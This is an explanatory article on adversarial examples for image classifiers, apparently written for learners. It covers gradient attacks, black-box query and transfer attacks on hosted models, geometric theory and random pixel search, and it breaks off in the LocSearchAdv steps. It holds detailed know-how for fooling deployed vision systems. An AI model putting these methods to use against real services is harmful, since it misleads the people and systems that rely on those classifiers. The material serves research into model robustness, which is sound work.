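# Finding image classifier errors with small perturbations and random local search

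## Adversarial examples and what a searcher can see

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "horse" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary photographs. But someone who searches can usually find a tiny change to a correctly labelled picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label, even though a person would see the same thing in both pictures. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers have known of the problem in deep networks since 2013, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still describes most state-of-the-art classifiers as susceptible.

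Some methods of finding these pictures require full access to the network's internals, while others only require the searcher to submit pictures and read the classifier's answers. The simplest methods that work without internal access use trial and error. The searcher starts from a picture that the classifier gets right (the seed image), alters it slightly at random, keeps the alteration if the answer has moved towards an error, and tries again.

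### Pictures, scores and the margin

A computer stores a greyscale picture as one number per pixel and a colour picture as three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Ordinary image files have 256 brightness levels, so the smallest step between levels is 1/255. A picture is then a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, and a classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into $K$ scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$. The classifier labels the picture with the class that has the highest score.

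Three public datasets recur in this research. MNIST holds handwritten digits at 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so $d$ is 784 and $K$ is 10. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, so $d$ is 3,072. ImageNet is far larger, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the annual competition built around it. Most attack papers use a version with 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size and are resized for each classifier. Inception v3, the ImageNet network attacked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. A method that tests one number at a time may be workable on MNIST but hopeless on ImageNet, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that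 a method will succeed on ImageNet.

For a picture with true label $y$, the margin loss is the true class's score minus the best score among the other classes:

$$L(x, y) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for frog. The margin, which is the cat score minus the highest other score, is 0.50. A small change to the picture then moves the scores to 0.45, 0.48 and 0.07, so the margin falls to −0.03 and the label becomes "dog". The label is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, and the margin's size gives a rough idea of how far off an error is. Some classifiers output probabilities, while others output raw scores called logits, which a final softmax step converts into probabilities. The softmax keeps the order of the classes, so the margin has the same sign whether it is computed from logits or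 probabilities, but its size differs.

The choice of what to minimise affects how small a change the search can find. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in a search that used the network's gradients, and the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best. They chose a margin computed from logits. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, performed worst, although earlier papers had mostly recommended it.

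### The formal definition

Let $x$ be a seed image that the classifier labels correctly as $y$. In the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, a picture $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \leq \hat{x}_i \leq 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

These conditions mean that the top class is no longer $y$, the change is no larger than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and every pixel value stays in the valid range. The seed must be classified correctly at the start so that ordinary mistakes are not counted. A classifier with 80% accuracy is wrong on a fifth of its images even without any perturbation.

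The attack is "untargeted" because any wrong label counts under this definition. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand, and is harder. In the untargeted case, finding an adversarial example means lowering the margin loss within the permitted region until it is below zero.

The subscript $p$ identifies the measure of the change, and three measures are common. For example, the pixel values of a four-pixel greyscale picture could change by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

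- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered pixels, so here it is 2. It ignores how much each one changed.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, here 0.4. It ignores how many numbers changed.

These measures can differ greatly for the same change to a picture. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight brightness steps. A change that uses the full budget everywhere alters all 1,024 pixels, has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and looks like faint grain. Turning a single black pixel white looks like adding a speck of dust. It has almost the same ℓ2 norm, about 1.73, but its ℓ0 norm is only 1 and its ℓ∞ norm is 1, the maximum possible. Published ℓ0 figures for colour pictures may not be comparable, because Carlini and Wagner count a pixel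 once however many of its three colour values change, while some other work counts each colour value separately.

In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Rounding matters at that scale because a search over continuous numbers can end on pixel values that an image file cannot store. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to the 256 available levels and, where rounding undid the misclassification, restored it by adjusting individual values.

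### The assumption that the label survives

The definition compares the classifier's answer on $\hat{x}$ with the label of $x$, without anyone checking that $\hat{x}$ still shows a cat. Every method in this field assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label unchanged. This assumption lets a program test millions of altered pictures without a person relabelling any of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes training on such pictures as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points".

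In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the point at which perturbations become large enough to change an image's true label. They altered MNIST digits within an ℓ∞ budget, trying to change what people saw, and counted a success when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on a new label. Their automated method succeeded on 21% of images at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When they made the changes by hand, they succeeded on 88% at 0.4. One model was mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer under any change of up to 0.4 for 87% of test images. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept returning the original label after the digit had changed.

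Those budgets are roughly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the team was trying to change the correct label, which an ordinary attack does not try to do. But labels can also change at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their most robust model. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The model's robustness probably matters, because an attack on a network that resists faint grain has to alter something that people also rely on. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people are more easily fooled by images made against robust networks. The assumption that a perturbed image keeps its label looks safe enough for an undefended classifier and a small budget, but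 for a hardened classifier some of the "errors" are images that a person would relabel too.

A better measure of distance would not be easy to build. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one that always places same-label pictures closer than different-label ones is as hard as the classification task. Anyone with such a measure could classify a new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

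### How the phenomenon came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the natural expectation that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise anything almost identical to it. They tested this by looking for the smallest change $r$, in ℓ2 norm, that would make the network give a wrong label $l$ of their choosing. Solving that problem exactly is hard. They minimised a weighted sum instead,

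$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r,\, l),$$

where the first term penalises large changes and the second is high as long as the network resists the label $l$. An optimiser called L-BFGS, which follows gradients, did the minimising, and a separate search found the smallest workable value of the weight $c$.

They succeeded on every sample for every network they studied. They made AlexNet, the ImageNet network that had started the deep learning boom a year earlier, classify various pictures as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. On MNIST, distortions averaging 0.058 reduced a small network with a test error of 1.64% to zero accuracy on its own training images. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and traces related attacks on spam filters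 back to 2004.

### Gradient methods as a reference point

The L-BFGS procedure was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the training loss, which is high when the network does badly on the true label $y$. The attacker therefore tries to raise $J$, unlike the margin loss, which the attacker tries to lower. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, this one step raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

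A single step trusts the gradient at $x$ over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and measures the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips any number that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They also trained networks on the pictures it produced, a defence known as adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified 46% of test images correctly under attack, a share called robust accuracy.

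FGSM and plain PGD are now outdated, although papers still explain newer methods by comparison with them. Researchers now usually test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. The best CIFAR-10 model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 had 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, when the best ordinary accuracy on clean images was close to 100%.

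### What the searcher can see

All the methods above are white-box, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the searcher can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, gradients or internal activations. Each submission is a query, and attacks are usually measured by how many queries they need, since a hosted service may charge for queries, limit them or flag large numbers of near-identical images. Black-box access does not always restrict the number of queries, though. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside an encrypted enclave, where queries are unlimited but the weights stay hidden.

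In score-based search, each query returns the class scores. The searcher can compute the margin from them and tell whether a change helped, even when the label stays the same. A white-box attacker has much more information, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every number in the picture. Estimating that gradient from scores, by changing each number slightly in turn, would need 3,072 extra queries per step for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,203 for an Inception v3 input.

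In label-only search (many papers call it "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the searcher sees only the top label. This reveals the sign of the margin but not its size, so a change that nearly causes an error looks the same as one that does nothing. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that such attacks can take up to tens of thousands of queries, while NIST writes that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. These figures are hard to compare without the budget and success rate for each.

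Real interfaces often return more than a label but less than the full set of scores. Some return scores for only the top few classes. The local search in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) needs only the probability of the true class and the list of top-ranked labels. Suya and colleagues found that the best attack they could build for top-few scores did worse than existing label-only attacks. Since a searcher can always ignore the extra scores, this result probably reflects where researchers have put their effort more than how useful those scores are.

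A searcher can also avoid querying the target during the attack itself, because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that pictures made to fool one MNIST network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, and that the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used the target to label a handful of pictures and trained a substitute network on those labels. They then shifted each picture in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, got labels for the new pictures, and retrained. After a few rounds, they ran a white-box attack on the substitute and sent the resulting pictures to the target. NIST classifies this as a score-query attack, but the paper assumes that the attacker sees only labels. A network hosted by the company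 MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the pictures, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

Transfer depends on the substitute resembling the target closely enough, and training the substitute takes resources that query counts don't include. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that training one for ImageNet is particularly demanding. The two approaches can also be combined. In what Suya and colleagues call hybrid attacks, a substitute supplies a promising starting point or a set of directions to try, and the attacker completes the search by querying the real target.

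## Why small perturbations cause errors and random noise seldom finds them

With the same limit on perturbation size, following the gradient usually finds an error in a few steps, while random search may try millions of perturbations and find none. The results differ mostly because of the direction of the perturbations. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and small changes to them add up to a large change in the classifier's score only if they all push the score the same way.

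### A linear classifier, worked through

Take a classifier that separates cats from dogs with a weighted sum of the pixel values:

$$L(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Here $L$ is the margin for a picture of a cat, so a negative value means "dog". Suppose every weight has the same size $a$ and only the signs differ. The attacker may change each number in the picture by at most $\varepsilon$.

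An attacker who knows the signs subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every number with a positive weight and adds $\varepsilon$ to every number with a negative weight. Each change lowers the margin by $\varepsilon a$, so the $d$ changes together lower it by $\varepsilon a d$.

An attacker who does not know the signs can choose each one at random. Each change then moves the margin up or down by $\varepsilon a$ with equal probability, so the average total is zero. The variances of independent changes add up to $d(\varepsilon a)^2$, so the typical size of the total (its standard deviation) is $\varepsilon a\sqrt{d}$. The aligned change is therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as a typical random one.

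On a CIFAR-10 picture, with weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the aligned change lowers the margin by 0.96. A change with random signs typically moves the margin by 0.017, and half the time it raises the margin. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and look equally faint. If the picture starts with a margin of 0.5, the aligned change needs to alter each number by just over four brightness steps to cause an error. A random change would need to alter each number by about 0.9, nearly the whole range from dark to bright, to succeed one time in six.

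How likely is a random change to get even a tenth of the aligned effect? On CIFAR-10, about 1,690 of the 3,072 coin flips would have to come out right, when chance gives 1,536. That is 5.5 standard deviations above the average. The odds worsen quickly as pictures get larger:

| Pictures | Numbers per picture ($d$) | Aligned effect ÷ typical random effect ($\sqrt{d}$) | Standard deviations to reach a tenth of the aligned effect | Chance per random try |
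|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 2.8 | about 1 in 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55 | 5.5 | about 1 in 67 million |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 388 | 38.8 | below 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |

Trying more random perturbations helps very little. On CIFAR-10, the best of a million would typically reach 4.9 standard deviations, or 9% of the aligned effect. Flipping one sign at a time and keeping each flip that lowers the margin would produce the whole aligned perturbation after about 3,072 queries.

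For any linear classifier, the aligned effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the typical random effect is $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The two effects are equal if only one pixel value matters, and the ratio between them is largest when all the weights are equal in size. The ratios of 55 and 388 are therefore upper limits for linear classifiers, and a classifier gets closer to them the more evenly it spreads its weight over the picture.

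Goodfellow and colleagues made the argument about aligned perturbations in 2014. They called the effect "accidental steganography", since a pattern too faint to see can outweigh everything visible in the picture. As a control for adversarial training, they also trained MNIST networks on pictures with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. A network trained without noise or adversarial examples misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with perturbations of that size. The error rate was 86.2% after training with noise that moved each pixel by exactly 0.25 up or down, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn evenly from the whole range. Training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise seldom gives a network hard examples to learn from, for the same reason that it seldom causes errors.

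### Curved boundaries and random subspaces

A neural network is not linear, and its decision boundary (the set of points where two classes tie for the top score) can bend. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) analyzes how far results for linear classifiers still hold when the boundary is curved. Let $r^*$ be the smallest change, in ℓ2 norm, that alters the label. Its length is the distance from the image to the boundary. For a linear classifier with $d$ input dimensions, a change in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $r^*$ to cause an error. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the shortest route, so only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each step's length is movement toward the boundary.

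Many attackers fall between pure chance and full knowledge. Suppose that an attacker draws $m$ random directions and may then combine them in whatever way works best. The possible combinations form a random subspace $S$ of dimension $m$, and the smallest successful change within it, $r_S^*$, has length

$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2.$$

This gives the result for random noise when $m = 1$ and for an unrestricted attack when $m = d$. The approximation is close once $m$ reaches a few hundred but much looser when $m = 1$.

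Because the required length grows only with the square root of the reduction in dimensions, a subspace with 1% of the dimensions contains a successful perturbation about ten times as long as the smallest one. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, that means tuning 1,505 numbers instead of 150,528. The smallest change that fools an undefended network is often so tiny that one ten times larger is still hard to see. A black-box searcher, who needs queries to explore each direction, may accept the larger perturbation in exchange for having fewer directions to explore. But the formula only shows that a small perturbation exists in the subspace. The searcher still has to find the right combination, and random draws from the subspace do no better on average than random draws from the whole space.

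For a curved boundary, the result holds only if the boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measured flatness with balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on whichever side has less room. The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has curvature zero. The condition is

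$$\kappa\,\|r\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac{m}{d},$$

where $\|r\|_2$ is the distance from the picture to that boundary and $\zeta$ is a constant close to 1 for large $m$. The radius must therefore be at least $5d/m$ times the distance to the boundary. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions that is 500 times, and for a single random direction on CIFAR-10 it is more than 15,000 times. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

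This curvature is very hard to measure in a real network, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction instead. They searched random subspaces for the smallest perturbations that changed the label, using four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 1,000 images for each network. Even in subspaces with only a hundredth of the full dimension, these perturbations were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted. This is strong evidence for subspaces of that size, but the comparison did not extend to single random directions, where the condition is strictest, so the $\sqrt{d}$ factor for pure noise depends more on theory. In a looser demonstration, they built a subspace from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. It had about 1/228 of the full dimension and still contained an invisible perturbation that changed the label.

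Later measurements explain why the linear approximation works so well for noise. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the geometry of these networks, the training loss around a typical picture curves strongly in only a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Nearly all of a random step falls in the flat directions. The shortest routes to the boundary are also similar across pictures and together span only a small part of the input space. As a result, a single fixed perturbation can fool a network on most pictures. Someone who knows something about these shared directions can therefore choose a much better subspace to search than a random one.

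### Predicting the nearest error from errors in noise

Noise does cause errors when it is strong enough. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the error rate in noise to predict how far away the nearest error is. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and recorded the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the network got wrong.

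Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at distance $D$ from the clean picture. Everything beyond it is an error, a region that mathematicians call a half-space. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate is then $\mu = \Phi(-D/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

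$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a network gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong at $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 5.54, away, which is 24 times as far. If a picture had only three numbers, a typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 away, closer than the error. With thousands of numbers, even a low error rate under heavy noise implies that some errors are too close to the original for a person to see the difference.

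A network's boundary need not be flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. Just as a circle has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with a given area, a half-space is farthest from the typical noisy copy of all error regions that contain a given share $\mu$ of the copies. So for any classifier with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Under heavy noise of $\sigma = 0.6$, for example, the error rate would have to be below one in $10^{15}$ for the typical noisy copy to be more than 5 units from any error.

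The theorem applies to noisy copies, but an attacker starts from a clean picture. For clean pictures, the formula is a prediction that assumes the boundary is roughly flat. Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

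The formula fits individual pictures less closely. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But PGD also found an "indri" error at only 0.024, so a prediction from one wrong class can badly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind. For a CIFAR-10 picture, Ford and colleagues report a predicted distance of 0.081 and a measured one of 0.159. One of the paper's figures seems to be wrong, because it gives an error rate of 0.21%, for which the formula yields about 0.115, while 0.081 matches a rate of 2.1%. With either rate, the prediction is within a factor of two of the measured distance.

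The formula can also convert a distance into an error rate. If the boundary near that CIFAR-10 picture is flat and 0.159 away, random changes of exactly 8/255 up or down would find an error about once in five million tries. That distance is about a tenth of the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Uniform noise within the permitted range would succeed less than once in $10^{17}$ tries. A picture can therefore have an error very close by and still pass any practical number of noise tests. Researchers have also measured low failure rates under uniform noise.

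### Whether noise errors and adversarial errors are one phenomenon

Ford and colleagues concluded that an adversarial example is the nearest point of an error region to the original image, and that an error caused by random noise is another point in the same region. They plotted two-dimensional slices of the input space, and in many of the slices both errors lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. For one CIFAR-10 picture, they also averaged many noisy copies that the network had misclassified. The noise had $\sigma = 0.05$, so a typical noisy copy lay about 2.8 from the original. The average was only 0.33 away, and the network misclassified it too. The closest error that PGD found was at 0.12. Averaging cancels the random parts of the noise and keeps the direction that the errors share.

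Training experiments give further support. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under shot noise, a common kind of camera noise, from 59.3% to 82.8%, and training on Gaussian noise moved adversarial examples somewhat farther from the original images. Several published defences that had only stopped gradient attacks, without removing the errors, did not improve accuracy under noise either.

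The half-space formula can explain why noise training gave almost no protection in the experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, a result that seems to contradict this view. Their FGSM attack changed all 784 pixels by 0.25, a Euclidean distance of 7. A network that made only one error in a million under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 could still have a flat boundary 1.2 away, so noise of the same size per pixel as the attack is far too weak to test this view. Ford and colleagues trained with much stronger noise relative to the perturbations they wanted to resist.

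The adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues is a more serious exception. It resists small ℓ∞ changes well but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network, with 78.2% against 96.9% under Gaussian noise and 27.5% against 81.4% under pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which protects it against small changes but little else. The link also does not extend to every kind of image damage. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. For ordinary networks trained on photographs, errors in noise and adversarial errors do seem to belong largely to the same regions, but training can reduce one kind of error without reducing the other.

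### Why the errors are so close

None of this explains why the boundary lies so close to ordinary pictures. Pictures of cats and dogs also differ in thousands of pixel values, and a classifier could in principle add up those differences into a margin that grows with $d$, as the attacker's effect does. Researchers disagree about why training does not produce such a margin.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, and these parts pass on small aligned changes without damping them. The success of FGSM, which takes a single straight step, supports this explanation, as does the way errors transfer between models. When a deep MNIST network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure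 for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns, was 54.3%. The radial basis function network also had an average confidence of only 1.2% on the FGSM examples it misclassified.

However, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarially trained networks have flatter boundaries than ordinary ones, and that penalising curvature during training gives robustness comparable to adversarial training. If linearity were the main cause, more robust networks should be less linear. Near-linearity explains why gradient attacks are easy and noise is weak, but not why the boundary is so close.

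A second group of researchers traces adversarial examples to ordinary test error. Their work includes Ford and colleagues' argument, as well as proofs that, for certain idealised distributions in many dimensions, any classifier with some test errors has an error close to almost every input. However, Dohmatob (2020) showed in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the arrangement of the classes can force errors under attack even on a classifier with no ordinary test errors. Suppose that a picture from one class lies within the attacker's budget of a picture from another. Either the classifier already mislabels the second picture, or it labels it correctly and the attacker can cause an error by turning the first picture into it. It is doubtful that photographs are arranged this way at the usual budgets, because people recognise them accurately and are much less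 easily fooled by the same perturbations.

The most influential account locates the cause in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

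$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary images, but a small, deliberately chosen perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use faint patterns that people can't see if those patterns predict the label. An attacker then only needs to reverse those patterns to cause an error.

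Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns. They perturbed each training picture until a network gave it a wrong label chosen beforehand, then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with cats filed under "dog", for example. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random. It still scored 43.7% when every class had one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

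The same account could also explain transfer, because different networks trained on similar data will pick up the same faint patterns. It conflicts with the idea that high dimension alone causes the errors. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network, although the pictures had as many pixels as before. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, however, the network resisted only weak attacks. It kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

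Researchers still disagree about how real these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that features as useful as natural ones should also be enough to learn good general representations of images, and questions whether non-robust features meet that standard. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset.

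One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common ImageNet network that computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. Natural pictures activate few features at a time, so the overlaps do little harm, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested the link in toy models and in a ResNet-18, and concluded that superposition is at least one cause and possibly the main one. Superposition would explain why perturbations look like noise, since they push on many unrelated features at once. It is consistent with the relabelling experiment only if different networks overlap their features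 in similar ways, because interference peculiar to one network should not help another network recognise real dogs.

Other work examines how much of the input space a network assigns to a class. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an MNIST network gave more than 50% probability to some digit on 98.35% of pictures of pure noise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects to the once common view that networks behave well on realistic pictures and badly elsewhere, because adversarial examples also exist among realistic pictures. It argues that the regions a network assigns to its classes extend in far too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples may require reducing that number. Theoretical work also continues, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its result.

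There may be no single cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence does not rule out others, and a critic, Preetum Nakkiran, soon built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs". When they ran the relabelling experiment with them, the new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. To see how common these bugs are, they trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and measured how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' answers, on a scale where 1 is the usual difference between two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the adversarial examples scored below 0.1, which suggests that they mostly depended on a quirk of one network. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255.

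The two kinds of error also differ in how precisely a search must aim to find them. Crawford and colleagues applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to their adversarial images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the examples built not to transfer returned to the correct label. Errors that survive these changes occupy broad regions, which small random steps have a fair chance of reaching. However, these percentages come from a gradient attack, and a random search might find a different mix of errors.

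## Greedy local search over a few pixels

The linear example suggested two ways to search without gradients: draw many random perturbations, or change one number at a time and keep the changes that help. In 2016 Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried a version of each on real networks. They changed a few pixels a lot, whereas most attacks change every pixel slightly. Their first method, RandAdv, picks pixels at random and doesn't use the results of earlier tries. Their second, LocSearchAdv, uses the network's probabilities to choose which pixels to change and where to search next.

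### RandAdv and critical pixels

RandAdv works on normalised images, in which zero is roughly average brightness, darker values are negative and brighter ones are positive. It picks one pixel at random and replaces each of its three colour values with $p$ or $-p$, keeping the original sign. If the network's label is now wrong, the pixel is critical. RandAdv then restores the image and picks again, for $U$ tries in total. It needs only the top label from the network.

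Because each try is an independent draw, the share of tries that cause an error is an unbiased estimate of the share of critical pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan set $U$ to half the number of pixels, or 512 for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the estimate's standard error is about two percentage points or less. The method is less dependable for finding a rare critical pixel. If a picture has exactly one, 512 draws miss it 61% of the time.

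They ran the test on 1,000 images from each dataset and ignored those the network already got wrong. On CIFAR-10 with $p = 100$, almost 80% of the pixels tried were critical. The share was lower on MNIST, where most pixels are background, and on STL10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs in which each pixel is a smaller part of the image. For ImageNet, they changed 50 random pixels at once, about 0.1% of the image, and allowed 5,000 tries.

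The highest figures, including the 80%, are less alarming than they sound because they describe inputs that can't occur as pictures. With the usual normalisation, CIFAR-10 values run from about −2 to 2, so a value of 100 is about fifty times the value for white, and no image file could store it. Setting a pixel's three colour values to 100 changes the image by a total of about 300, while faint grain of 8/255 on all 3,072 values adds up to about 385 on the same scale. One such pixel therefore gives a roughly linear network nearly as large a push as grain over the whole picture. The share of critical pixels rose with $p$, but some pixels were critical even at $p = 1$, which is within the normal range. One changed the classification from automobile to truck, and another changed it from cat to dog.

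### LocSearchAdv, round by round

LocSearchAdv produces only valid pictures, and it tries to lower the probability of the true class. Each round goes as follows:

1. Take a set of candidate pixels. In the first round this is a random 10% of the picture.
2. Probe each candidate separately: copy the current picture, set that one pixel to $\pm p$ as in RandAdv, and record the probability of the true class.
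3. Keep the $t$ pixels whose probes gave the lowest probability.
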